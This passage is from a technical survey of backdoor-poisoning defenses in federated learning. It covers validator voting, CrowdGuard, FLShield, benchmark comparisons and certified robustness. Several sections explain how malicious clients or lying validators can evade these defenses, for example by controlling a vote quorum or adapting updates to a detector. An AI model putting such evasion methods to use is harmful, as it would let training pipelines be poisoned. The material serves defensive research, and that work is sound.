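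### Voting on each new global model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, add a vote to every round. The server averages the updates as usual, then sends the new global model to a random group of clients together with a series of earlier models that passed the vote. Each validator runs all the models on its own examples and calculates two error rates for every class y. One is the share of examples that belong to y but get another label, and the other is the share that belong elsewhere but get the label y. The validator then works out how much each rate changed from one model to the next:

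v(y) = [e_old(y → other) − e_new(y → other), e_old(other → y) − e_new(other → y)]

With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives 20 numbers, which the validator treats as a point. It measures how isolated the latest point is from its nearest neighbors among the points from earlier steps. If the latest point is more isolated than recent ones were on average, the validator votes to reject. When votes to reject reach a quorum q, the server discards the round and returns to the previous global model.

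Suppose a validator has 500 images, and the number of mislabeled cars has recently changed by about one per round. The new model mislabels six more cars than the last one and labels all six as birds. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, but two of the 20 numbers are six times their usual size.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, with ten training and ten validating in each round, and a quorum of five. After 10,000 clean rounds of training, one attacker used model replacement to make the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. No validator had such a picture. With 21 earlier models for comparison, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. A server voting alone on its own data also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. Voting helps because isolated mistakes don't reach the quorum. If each of ten validators independently raised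 a false alarm 15% of the time, five or more would do so in the same round only 1% of the time.

These figures rest on at most 15 attacks per setting. The clients made no mistakes on FEMNIST, but there the attacker made the model mislabel an entire class, which any validator with examples of that class could notice. The number of earlier models also matters a lot. With 11, the clients missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 31, they missed up to 60% on CIFAR-10.

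*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), which presents a rival defense, reports a backdoor accuracy of 80% when BaFFLe was tested against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10. The test may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage because it used a much less mature model, and honest rounds still change error rates a lot at that stage.

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that discarding whole rounds also lets attackers stall the training. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten clients train in each round, about 65% of rounds include at least one attacker. If all attackers were active, a vote that made no mistakes would discard all of those rounds.

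### When liars can decide the vote

Malicious validators can vote to accept a backdoored model or to reject a clean one. Suppose m of n validators lie, a honest validators raise a false alarm about a clean model, and b honest validators miss a backdoor. A clean model then gets m + a votes for rejection, and a backdoored one gets n − m − b. The vote gives the right answer in both cases only if

m + a < q ≤ n − m − b

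The table shows which quorums work with ten validators.

| Liars | No honest mistakes | One false alarm, two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | None |
| 5 | None | None |

With a quorum of five and the honest mistakes in the last column, four lying validators can get a clean model rejected with five votes against it and a backdoored model accepted with only four. If 10% of a large population is malicious, a random panel of ten will include four or more liars in about 1.3% of rounds, or about six rounds out of 500. The attackers also need a malicious update in the same round, but a single success may be enough, because later validators look for sudden changes from the last accepted model, which now contains the backdoor.

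Honest validators' mistakes limit how many liars the vote can tolerate. Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who adjusted the update until the model made no unwanted errors on the attacker's own clean images. The vote still caught nearly all of these attacks, but in the worst cases only five of the ten validators recognized the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues calculate from this that the vote can tolerate up to three liars, but they did not simulate any. Three liars would leave seven honest validators, of whom three or four would spot the backdoor. For the vote to work, the quorum would have to be exactly four, four of the seven would have to spot the backdoor, and none could raise a false alarm about a clean model. With the quorum of five used in the main tests, replacing one of the five validators who noticed the backdoor with a liar would have let the model through.

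The same two limits apply to training without a server in *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026). The number of confirmations needed to reject a neighbor's update must be higher than the likely number of attackers, but low enough for honest neighbors to supply on their own.

To deter lying, *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) requires each voter to put down a deposit γ, which voters on the losing side forfeit to the winners. Liars each lose γ when they are a minority, but if they make up a share r of voters above one half, each gains γ(1 − r)/r, which is two thirds of a deposit at 60%. The scheme therefore punishes liars only when a majority would outvote them anyway. An attacker may also value the backdoor more than the deposit. In *PoCQ* (2026), validators instead publish evidence that other participants can recompute and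 use to challenge a false report.

### CrowdGuard and the hidden layers

CrowdGuard has clients test each submitted model so the server can drop the bad ones before averaging the rest. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor changes the network's internal activity even on ordinary images that it still labels correctly. Each validating client therefore runs its own examples through every client's model and records the output of every layer, so the attacker can't hide the backdoor in an unchecked layer.

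For each layer, the validator measures the distance d between a client's outputs and those of the global model. It divides this by the same distance for its own model, which it knows to be clean, and magnifies the result:

s = sgn(d/d_own − 1) × (d/d_own − 1)²

If the validator's own distance is 0.2, a model at 0.3 scores 0.25 and a model at 0.6 scores 4, which is 16 times as much for twice the distance. The validator averages these scores by class and condenses them to one number per model. If every model is clean, the numbers should spread out evenly on both sides of their median. The validator checks this with statistical tests. If the numbers fail, it splits the models into two groups, removes the smaller one and tests again. Repeating this helps when attackers have planted different backdoors, because the models carrying them would not form one group.

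In the main CIFAR-10 test, nine of 20 clients were malicious and used constrain-and-scale. CrowdGuard caught all nine without rejecting an honest client, and backdoor accuracy fell from 80% to 0%. Its detection was also perfect with 49 malicious clients out of 100, and with ten clients who each held a different class of image. It failed only in the first round of training a model from random parameters, when it accepted every update, but the backdoor had no effect that early. The main comparison covers a single round, so it doesn't show how well the defense would work over a whole training run.

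Each validator returns a ballot that marks every model as clean or poisoned. With nine malicious validators among 20, a simple majority is fragile because rejecting a model takes 11 votes and only 11 validators are honest. When Rieger and colleagues had the malicious validators accept every model and added two mistakes by honest validators, a majority vote let two of the nine malicious models through. CrowdGuard caught all nine. It sorts the ballots into two groups, drops the smaller group, and adopts the most common ballot in the other. This depends on honest validators returning mostly identical ballots. If each honest validator had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each of 20 models, only 36% of their ballots would be free of mistakes.

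### FLShield and blended models

Showing one client's model to another can compromise privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from an update. To prevent this, CrowdGuard keeps the models inside a secure enclave, a part of the validator's processor that the device's owner cannot read. The vote can still be dishonest, because a malicious client can feed the enclave false examples.

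FLShield needs no such hardware on the clients, because validators see only blends of several updates. In one version, the server makes a blend for each client from 25% of that client's update and 75% of a weighted average of the others, giving more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. In the other, the server clusters the updates and averages each cluster. Validators then calculate how much each blend improves on the previous global model for every class i:

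Lᵢ = (mean loss of the global model on class i) − (mean loss of the blend on class i)

The loss depends on how much probability a model gives the correct answer, so it can reveal damage before any predicted label changes. When Kabir and colleagues used accuracy instead of loss in a test where the attacker relabeled one class as another, the server accepted 26% of the malicious blends, up from none with loss.

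The server removes outlying reports, averages the rest and scores each blend by its worst class. If a blend lowers the loss by 0.05 on nine classes and raises it by 0.20 on the tenth, its average improvement is still positive, but its score is −0.20. The server keeps the better half of the blends, then clips and averages the individual updates behind them. In one test, backdoor accuracy was 0.4% when the server averaged the selected updates, but 51% when it averaged the blends themselves, even though they contained only 8.6% malicious material.

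With 40% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FLShield did about as well as a server that knew which clients to exclude:

| Attack | No defense | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, one blend per client | All attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger | 66.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Southwest planes | 85.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Green cars | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kabir and colleagues also let malicious validators alter their reports just enough to promote malicious blends. Backdoor accuracy with the distributed trigger stayed below 2.5%. The filter for outlying reports is essential here, because without it the server caught only 10% of malicious updates in the relabeling attack.

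Keeping only the better half of the blends discards the other half even when nobody is attacking, which with one blend per client means losing half of all honest updates. *FedSurrogate* also argues that legitimate updates can look inconsistent to validators with different data, and Ye and colleagues found that detection before averaging generally gets much worse on non-IID data.

### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

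Validators rarely have inputs with the trigger, so all three defenses look for side effects on ordinary inputs. Kabir and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid these side effects without giving up the backdoor. With four poisoned images in each training batch of 64, the malicious blends ranked in the better half, but backdoor accuracy was only 3.3% even with no defense. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the backdoor work but also made the blends score worse.

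That trade-off applies to the fixed, distributed trigger in this experiment. Neither CrowdGuard nor FLShield was tested against triggers that the attacker optimizes against the current model, which can work with a much smaller change. The proof by Wang and colleagues implies that a backdoor can, in principle, have no side effects on a given set of ordinary inputs. The attacker would need the validators' examples to be sure of this, so the defense depends on the attacker's data being a poor substitute for theirs.

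### Privacy and cost on phones

BaFFLe exposes the least client data, because validators see only global models and the vote works even when secure aggregation hides individual updates. For FLShield, Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 CIFAR-10 images and scored the results on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical. The best reconstruction scored 0.09 from a single client's update and 0.48 from a cluster's blended update. But unless the server sets a minimum cluster size, an unusual client can end up alone in a cluster, and the blend is then just that client's update. *SLVR* (2025) avoids showing updates to validators by using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another.

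Testing also takes time and data. In CrowdGuard, checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an enclave on a server processor, compared with 18.1 seconds outside it. That adds little time for a hospital that spends much longer on training. In a round with 1,000 phones and a 10 MB model, each validator would have to download 10 GB and, even at the server's speed, spend about 25 minutes on the tests. Rieger and colleagues suggest using only some clients as validators. This spares the other phones, but each selected phone would still have to download and test every model, and a randomly chosen panel could have a malicious majority.

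BaFFLe needs about 200 MB of earlier models per validator, though Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB. The clients selected to train in the next round can validate the model before they start, so the vote needs no extra exchange with the server.

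## How the defenses fare in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defenses. They chose the data, the attacks and the number of malicious clients, and they knew how to tune their methods. Other researchers have since run many defenses under the same conditions, and most did far worse.

### One setup for many defenses

The BackFed benchmark, a version of which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues start from a model that has reached 74% accuracy after 2,000 rounds of honest training. They train it for another 300 rounds with the defense on, and then the attack runs for 300 rounds. The attacker controls 10 of the 100 clients but doesn't know which defense the server uses. The server picks ten clients at random each round, and any malicious client it picks poisons 20 of the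 64 images in every training batch. The Dirichlet parameter is 0.5. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Defense | Fixed pattern | Rare images | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
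| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |

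Against the fixed pattern, several defenses did worse than no defense. This may be partly because Dao and colleagues fixed the server's learning rate at 0.1 for methods that have one, which slows a backdoor down, while rules such as the trimmed mean may have run without that reduction. The lifespans fit this explanation, since the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack with plain averaging but only 20 with the trimmed mean.

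Krum and the robust learning rate have the best results among the aggregation rules, but both have serious weaknesses. Dao and colleagues call Krum reliable against attacks that continue over many rounds, yet they report an ASR of 96.5% for rare images on FEMNIST. With the robust learning rate, ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 100% at some point under every attack, although the average at the end was much lower. A model released in the wrong round would therefore have contained a working backdoor.

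The robust learning rate also lowered accuracy a lot. In a test without attackers, a model trained from scratch reached 27.9% accuracy with this defense, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg. Accuracy was 73.3% with norm clipping, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 54.1% with the median, and 10.2% with FoolsGold. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest switching the robust learning rate on only near convergence, which should avoid some of the loss.

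### What the detectors caught

In a BackFed round with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected clients are malicious on average, so if a server rejected clients at random, about 15% of those it rejected would be malicious. FLAME did worse than this in the fixed-pattern test, where only 4.1% of the clients it rejected were malicious. Rejecting honest clients also gives any remaining attacker a larger share of the average. If the server drops four honest clients out of ten, a remaining attacker's weight rises from a tenth to a sixth.

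BackdoorIndicator rejects almost all updates, which makes it appear to be the only detector that handles A3FL. In the A3FL test, it caught 93.5% of the malicious updates, but only 12.9% of the updates it rejected were malicious, so it must have rejected almost all the honest ones too. In rounds without attackers, it rejected 99.1% of honest updates. Rejecting so many updates makes a model hard to backdoor, but also prevents it from learning much.

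Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum a large advantage. In each round, they told the server exactly how many updates were malicious, which no real server knows, and the server discarded that many. Even so, Multi-Krum missed 15% to 18% of the malicious updates, and ASR for rare images was 35.4%, although the paper's text puts it below 20%.

In BackFed's tests, IBA still reached a 100% attack success rate when Multi-Krum removed 82% of its updates. Removing malicious updates can only solve part of the problem, because IBA's triggers can fool even a clean model. Three of the four researchers behind BackFed also helped develop IBA, so they probably knew how to use it effectively.

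The ranking of the detectors also changes with the dataset. Against the fixed pattern, DeepSight caught 10.4% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST, while Multi-Krum caught 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on FEMNIST. An operator who chose a detector based on one of these tests could easily pick the worst detector for the other dataset.

### Errors in the code

Part of the confusion comes from errors in the code that researchers publish with their attacks. Besides the impossible pixel values in A3FL, Dao and colleagues found that most attacks add the trigger after the software normalizes the image (rescales its pixel values for the model), but a real attacker can only change the image before that step. The code for 3DFed, an attack that adapts to several defenses, miscalculated the distances that DeepSight uses for clustering. This made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious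 updates and made 3DFed look stronger than it was.

Some attacks also depend on favorable conditions. Neurotoxin and Chameleon work better when all malicious clients train on the same data, because their updates then change the same parts of the model. In the conference version, Dao and colleagues report that most attacks need so much training time that a server could block them by setting a strict deadline.

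BackFed may contain errors of its own. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME depends heavily on its clustering settings, and that poor settings could make it reject honest clients. In all five CIFAR-10 tests, exactly 40% of the clients FLDetector rejected were malicious, and it caught exactly 20% of the malicious updates. Five quite different attacks should not produce identical figures, so FLDetector's poor result may reflect BackFed's implementation more than the method.

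### Six kinds of uneven data

Ye and colleagues focused on differences between honest clients. They tested nine detectors, mainly against the distributed trigger, with 30% of clients malicious and 25 of 100 clients participating in each round. In some tests, each client had images from only two or three classes, or a mix of classes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. In others, clients had different amounts of data or images with different levels of noise. In the rest, the differences came from real data, either handwriting grouped by writer or loan applications grouped by the applicant's state.

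They counted a defense as successful if ASR fell below 20% and main-task accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. By this standard, noise in the images and differences in handwriting did little harm. Differences in the mix of classes did the most, and ASR usually stayed above 90% when a detector failed for that reason. Each detector relies on a premise that such differences can undermine:

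| Detector | Premise | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FreqFed | Honest updates form one dense group | Clients with different classes send scattered updates |
| Multi-metrics | A client's total distance from the others gives it away | The total hides which clients it differs from |
| FL-Defender | A backdoor stands out in the last layer | An unusual mix of classes changes that layer too |
| FoolsGold | Malicious updates resemble one another | Attackers with different classes send different updates |
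| FLTrust | The server's data represent the clients' data | Honest updates point away from the server's |
| FLDetector | The global model's movement predicts honest updates | One prediction doesn't fit clients with different data |
| CrowdGuard | A backdoored model behaves unlike honest ones inside | Honest models favor their own most common class, much as a backdoored model favors its target |
| FLShield | A backdoored model has a higher loss on validators' data | Honest models also do badly on classes they rarely saw |

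On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when the Dirichlet parameter fell below 0.4 (lower values mean the data is split more unevenly among clients). At 0.1, the attack success rate was 91.9%. Papers on backdoors use values both above and below 0.4, so two papers could test FLAME on CIFAR-10 and reach opposite conclusions.

Harder tasks had a similar effect. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, with more variety among them. Nearly every detector failed on it, and FLShield failed even with IID data. Larger networks also led to more failures. Ye and colleagues attribute this to honest clients' models developing in more varied directions, which makes a malicious one harder to detect.

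An attacker can make detection harder by using a weaker attack. When each client had data from two classes, FLAME stopped attackers who trained on their data three or more times per round but missed those who trained on it once. In the same setting, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and succeeded when they poisoned 40%. A detector therefore has to catch the weaker attack too, since it may still be enough to plant the backdoor. In general, a defense only succeeded if it caught more than 95% of malicious updates. With seven or eight attackers per round, a detector that misses 5% still lets through, on average, more than one malicious update every three rounds.

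### When every client has one class

In the most extreme case, each honest client has images of only one class. One client might have only cats, all labeled "cat", while an attacker has only unusual photographs of planes, all labeled "truck". Both give a single label to a kind of image that few others have, and nobody else has the data to tell which label is wrong.

Ye and colleagues simulated an attack on rare images, in which FLDetector and FLShield gave attackers better scores than honest clients. The global model learned little from the honest clients, whose updates conflicted, and more from the attackers, whose updates were similar. The attackers' updates were therefore easier to predict, and their models had a lower loss on malicious validators' data.

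Only FoolsGold stopped the attack, and it did so because the malicious clients had similar data and sent similar updates. They could have evaded FoolsGold by adding random noise. Ye and colleagues conclude that better scores will bring only small improvements when clients' data are this uneven, but they still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when the data are fairly alike.

### Why FLAME passes one test and fails another

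That recommendation is hard to reconcile with BackFed's results. Both studies tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and a distributed trigger. Ye and colleagues count FLAME's result as a success, but BackFed reports an ASR of 49.6% with FLAME, which is worse than the 37.8% without a defense.

One important difference is the number of attackers per round. Ye and colleagues had seven or eight among 25 clients, who could form a visible group. The *FedSurrogate* tests, in which FLAME held ASR to 1.9%, also had several attackers in every round. BackFed usually has one or two among ten, and a lone malicious update can easily sit closer to the center than an honest update from a client with unusual data. BackFed's attacks also start from a trained model, and its clustering settings may not suit FLAME. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time,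 so the cause remains uncertain. For phones, however, rounds with a lone attacker are more realistic.

### How honest clients train

Researchers usually describe the attacker's training settings in detail but pay less attention to those of honest clients. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) reviews 15 attack papers and finds that the honest clients' settings were often chosen with little justification. In A3FL's tests, for example, honest clients' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began, so they could correct the model only in tiny steps. With a constant rate of 0.02, the average attack success rate after the attack was about 42% lower and the backdoor's lifespan was up to 79% shorter, although main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

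A simple model shows why this matters. If all honest clients share one goal and all malicious clients another, a training round changes the model as follows:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η [(1 − α) g_honest + αβ g_malicious]

Here α is the share of malicious clients, η is the honest clients' learning rate, β is how many times larger the attackers' rate is, and the two g terms are the gradients. If the gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions, the attackers prevail only when αβ is greater than 1 − α. If 10% of clients are malicious, their learning rate has to be more than nine times the honest clients' rate. A higher honest rate forces the attackers to raise theirs too, and eventually such large steps ruin the model or make the attack easy to notice.

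Lachnit and Karame searched for training settings for honest clients that work against four attacks, with and without defenses. For CIFAR-10, they recommend a learning rate that starts at 0.15 and falls slowly, ten passes over the local data per round and batches of 32 images. Even when attackers tuned their own settings in response, Chameleon's attack success rate during the attack fell from 72.3% to 12.3% without any defense, while main-task accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. The backdoor, which had previously lasted 312 rounds, disappeared as soon as the attack stopped.

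A3FL was much more resistant. Its attack success rate fell by only 10.3 percentage points during the attack but by 51.5 points afterwards, and the backdoor's lifespan shrank by 98.6%. Better settings mainly make the backdoor fade faster once the attack ends, so they protect an operator who can wait for the attacker to leave. They do much less against a malicious hospital that takes part in every round.

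The new settings more than tripled the work for the selected clients. Lachnit and Karame argue that the settings add little or no computation, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But the clients went through their data ten times per round instead of twice, for a total of 1,640 passes instead of 494. The extra work may be acceptable for a bank, but on phones it uses battery and makes a client more likely to drop out.

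Lachnit and Karame also found that FoolsGold combines well with these settings, with main-task accuracy of about 85%. In BackFed, it left the model barely able to classify anything. Lachnit and Karame used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, so their clients were more alike, which should make FoolsGold penalize a larger number of honest clients. The gap therefore probably comes from the implementation or training settings rather than the data.

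### Six pitfalls in testing

Khan and colleagues examined how 50 defense papers ran their tests and identified six pitfalls. They then repeated tests of the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, a method for rebuilding a model after an attack. The results below show how fragile the published conclusions are, but they don't measure how well the defenses stop backdoors, because the attacks lowered overall accuracy instead of planting backdoors.

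| Pitfall | Share of papers | What happened in a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only MNIST | An attack on the trimmed mean cost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar clients | About 50% use IID data | Accuracy under attack was 80% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 59% at 0.1 |
| Slow training | About 40% have clients send a single gradient per round | An attack on MNIST cut accuracy from 96% to 81%, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg |
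| Small scale | 76% do not test a phone-like setting | With few enough malicious clients, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | FLDetector caught every attacker on MNIST, then missed all of them when they adapted |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% do not report results for each client | A model with 48% overall accuracy averaged only 27% across classes |

Some of these pitfalls make a defense look better than it is, but slow training makes it look weaker, because the attackers have more rounds in which to do damage. The test with few malicious clients suggests that some defenses may not be needed against attacks on overall accuracy.

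To evade FLDetector, the attackers calculated the server's prediction of their next update and added a change about as large as honest clients' usual deviation from it. On FEMNIST, honest clients differed so much that FLDetector missed every attacker even without this adaptation. A backdoor attacker could also hide a malicious change within honest clients' usual deviation.

FedRecover was much less attractive when a faster training algorithm was used. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed a fifth of their updates afresh. Retraining with honest clients for the equivalent 40 rounds reached about 80% and didn't require the server to store old updates.

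The last pitfall matters a lot for backdoors. In the test with 48% overall accuracy, one class had ten times as many training images as each of the others, and the good results on that class hid the damage to the others. An attack on a rare class, or on something only a few users type, could similarly go unnoticed in an overall score.

### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider production systems highly robust, even with simple defenses, because so few clients are likely to be malicious. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which runs such systems and knows them well, but also has an interest in this conclusion.

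Khan and colleagues found further support in a word-prediction task with 342,477 Stack Overflow users. Attacks by 20% of clients seriously damaged plain averaging, but attacks by less than 2% had no effect. This confirmation isn't fully independent, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both papers. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage with only 0.01% malicious clients on other datasets, so the safe level seems to depend on the task.

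Neither paper tested backdoors, as Lachnit and Karame point out about the work of Shejwalkar and colleagues. For backdoors, the number of malicious updates that reach the server matters more than the share of malicious clients. If 0.01% of the Stack Overflow users were malicious and the server picked 50 clients per round, it would pick a malicious one about once every 200 rounds, or seven or eight times in a training run of 1,500 rounds. With 1,000 clients per round, the same run would include about 150 malicious updates. BackFed's attackers send about 300 malicious updates in 300 rounds.

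BackFed also includes an attack closer to the rare case, in which the malicious clients take part in only one round and scale up their updates. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 99.4% with plain averaging, so a small share of attackers does not make an undefended system safe. Norm clipping reduced ASR to 0%, and the trimmed mean reduced it to 0.8%. Krum did very well against the longer attack but left ASR at 75.8% in this one. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the scaled updates lying close to one another. On FEMNIST, ASR with Krum was only 0.6%.

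Shejwalkar and colleagues' advice to rely on simple defenses therefore seems sound for phones, as long as the server clips updates and rarely selects attackers. Lycklama and colleagues found the same for a single malicious update, even when the backdoor targeted rare inputs. The evidence is weaker for optimized triggers because BackFed's one-round test used only a fixed pattern.

None of this helps a group of ten hospitals with one malicious member. BackFed's longer test also averaged one attacker per round, and in that test clipping lowered the fixed pattern's attack success rate by only about nine percentage points.

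## Guarantees against a bounded number of malicious clients

Every attack success rate (ASR) in the comparisons so far comes from a particular attack, and a better attack could raise it. A certificate removes this uncertainty for one input at a time. It is a proof that the model's prediction for that input would be the same whatever a limited number of malicious clients did during training. If F(C, x) is the label that input x receives after training by honest clients C, a certificate for m malicious clients means that

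F(C′, x) = F(C, x)

for every C′ that results when at most m of those clients turn malicious. They may change their data, edit their updates and work together. The largest m for which this holds is the input's certified security level, which can differ from one input to the next.

Certified accuracy at m is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certified level is at least m. If it is 80% at m = 20, no attack by 20 malicious clients can reduce accuracy on the test set below 80%. Actual accuracy under attack may be higher.

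Against a backdoor, a certificate has to cover the input containing the trigger. It guarantees that this input gets the same label as it would after clean training, which only helps if that label is correct. An optimized trigger such as IBA's may make even a cleanly trained model misclassify the input, in which case the certificate guarantees the wrong label.

Plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one client is malicious, because model replacement lets that client choose the whole model. Theorems about robust rules such as Krum concern gradients or parameters and do not guarantee any single prediction. Certificates for centralized training usually limit the number of poisoned examples, but one malicious client can poison all of its own examples. Even in centralized training, existing certificates against poisoning depend on simple randomization, such as training on random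 subsets of the data, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). The paper proposes a framework for more complex randomization.

### Voting among models trained on random subsets

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides certificates that hold however the malicious clients behave. The server picks k of the n clients at random, trains a complete global model with only those clients, and repeats this with new subsets. Each input then gets the label that the most models predict. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose subsets include it.

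There are C(n, k) ways to choose k clients out of n, and C(n − m, k) of them avoid all m malicious clients. The share of subsets free of attackers is therefore C(n − m, k) / C(n, k). Let p_y be the share of all possible models that vote for the winning label y, and p_z the share that vote for the runner-up z. In the worst case, every corrupted model would have voted for y and now votes for z, so each one narrows the lead by two votes. Label y still wins if

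p_y − p_z > 2 × [1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)]

Suppose there are 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each model is trained by ten of the clients. The share of possible groups of ten with no malicious client is (980 × 979 × … × 971) / (1,000 × 999 × … × 991), or 81.6%. The attackers can corrupt the models trained by the other 18.4%, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 36.7 percentage points. If 70% of the models vote for "7" and 30% for "1", the attackers can at worst change the result to 51.6% against 48.4%, and "7" still wins. They could reverse a vote of 65% to 35%. Cao and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the training algorithm, no method can certify protection against more malicious clients from the same votes.

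With the same 20 attackers, the required lead grows quickly with the size of the subsets:

| Clients per model | Models free of attackers | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 81.6% | 36.7 points |
| 20 | 66.5% | 67.0 points |
| 40 | 43.8% | Impossible |

Small subsets tolerate more attackers but produce weaker models, because each model learns from fewer clients' data.

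Ten clients can be chosen from 1,000 in more than 10²³ ways, too many to train a model for each, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models and used their votes to calculate a conservative lower bound on p_y. The chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong is at most one in 1,000. If the vote is too close, the system gives no answer.

On the MNIST digits, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000 and fell to zero at 61. Part of this limit comes from sampling. If every possible model agreed, the limit would be 66 malicious clients. But when all 500 sampled models agree, the server can conclude only that at least 96.8% of all possible models would, at the required confidence level, which lowers the limit to 60. With much more uneven data, certified accuracy was still 83% with ten malicious clients.

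The second test used sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people to recognize activities such as walking or sitting. The server trained a model for each of the 435 possible pairs of users, so there was no sampling error. Certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious users, because fewer than half of the pairs were then free of attackers.

### One spoiled vote per attacker

Random subsets overlap, so one malicious client can corrupt many models. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with disjoint groups. The server assigns groups with a hash function, which turns each client's user ID into a seemingly random group number. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so they cannot switch groups. Each group trains its own model, and each model has one vote.

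A malicious client can now spoil at most one vote. In the worst case, m attackers are in m different groups that would all have voted for the winner, and they switch those votes to the runner-up. The prediction cannot change as long as

m ≤ (n_y − n_z − t) / 2

where n_y and n_z are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 360 of 500 groups vote for "7" and 100 vote for "1". FLCert gives ties to the lower label, so t is 1 and the prediction withstands 129 malicious clients. With 130, the vote could be tied at 230 each, and "1" would win.

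The calculation also works in reverse, which matters because an operator never knows whether malicious clients have already altered the votes. If up to m clients are malicious and the winner leads by more than 2m votes, it would also have won without them.

On MNIST, with 1,000 clients split into 500 groups, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 81% when the data was evenly mixed across clients and 74% when clients' data differed more. The groups had two clients on average, so a typical model was trained on only about 120 images. That can be enough for handwritten digits but would be far too little for most tasks.

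Disjoint groups also need no sampling estimate. This made a large difference on CIFAR-10 and the activity data, where the server trained only 20 and 15 models, respectively. With so few models, the estimate for random subsets was too uncertain to certify robustness against even one malicious client. With 500 models, random subsets did better than disjoint groups against many attackers and worse against few.

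*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Each disjoint group of agents trains its own policy, and the proof is based on how many policies vote for each action.

### Groups that resemble the whole

Hashing assigns clients to groups regardless of their data. If each client has only two of the ten digits, some groups of five will lack several digits by chance, and their models will often vote wrongly even without attackers. *CARVY-FL* is designed to give every group the same mix of data as the whole population. Each client first makes one training pass over its data and sends the update to the server. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and clusters the results, on the assumption that clients with similar data send similar updates. It then builds each group by taking one client from every cluster.

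In the tests, 100 clients fell into five types of 20 clients each, and each type had two of the ten classes. CARVY-FL formed 20 groups of five, and FLCert also used 20 groups. With 50 MNIST images per client, their accuracy without attackers was almost the same, 90.2% for CARVY-FL and 89.7% for FLCert. But the votes in CARVY-FL were less divided, so it could tolerate more attackers:

| Certified accuracy stays above | FLCert | CARVY-FL |
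|---|---|---|
| 80% | Up to 2 malicious clients | Up to 5 |
| 60% | Up to 3 | Up to 9 |
| 40% | Up to 4 | Up to 9 |
| 20% | Up to 5 | Up to 9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, CARVY-FL also tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients for similar certified accuracy. Grouping similar clients, a common way to handle non-IID data, had the opposite effect. With this grouping, accuracy on MNIST was only 26.7% even without attackers, because a model trained only on 0s and 1s cannot recognize a 7.

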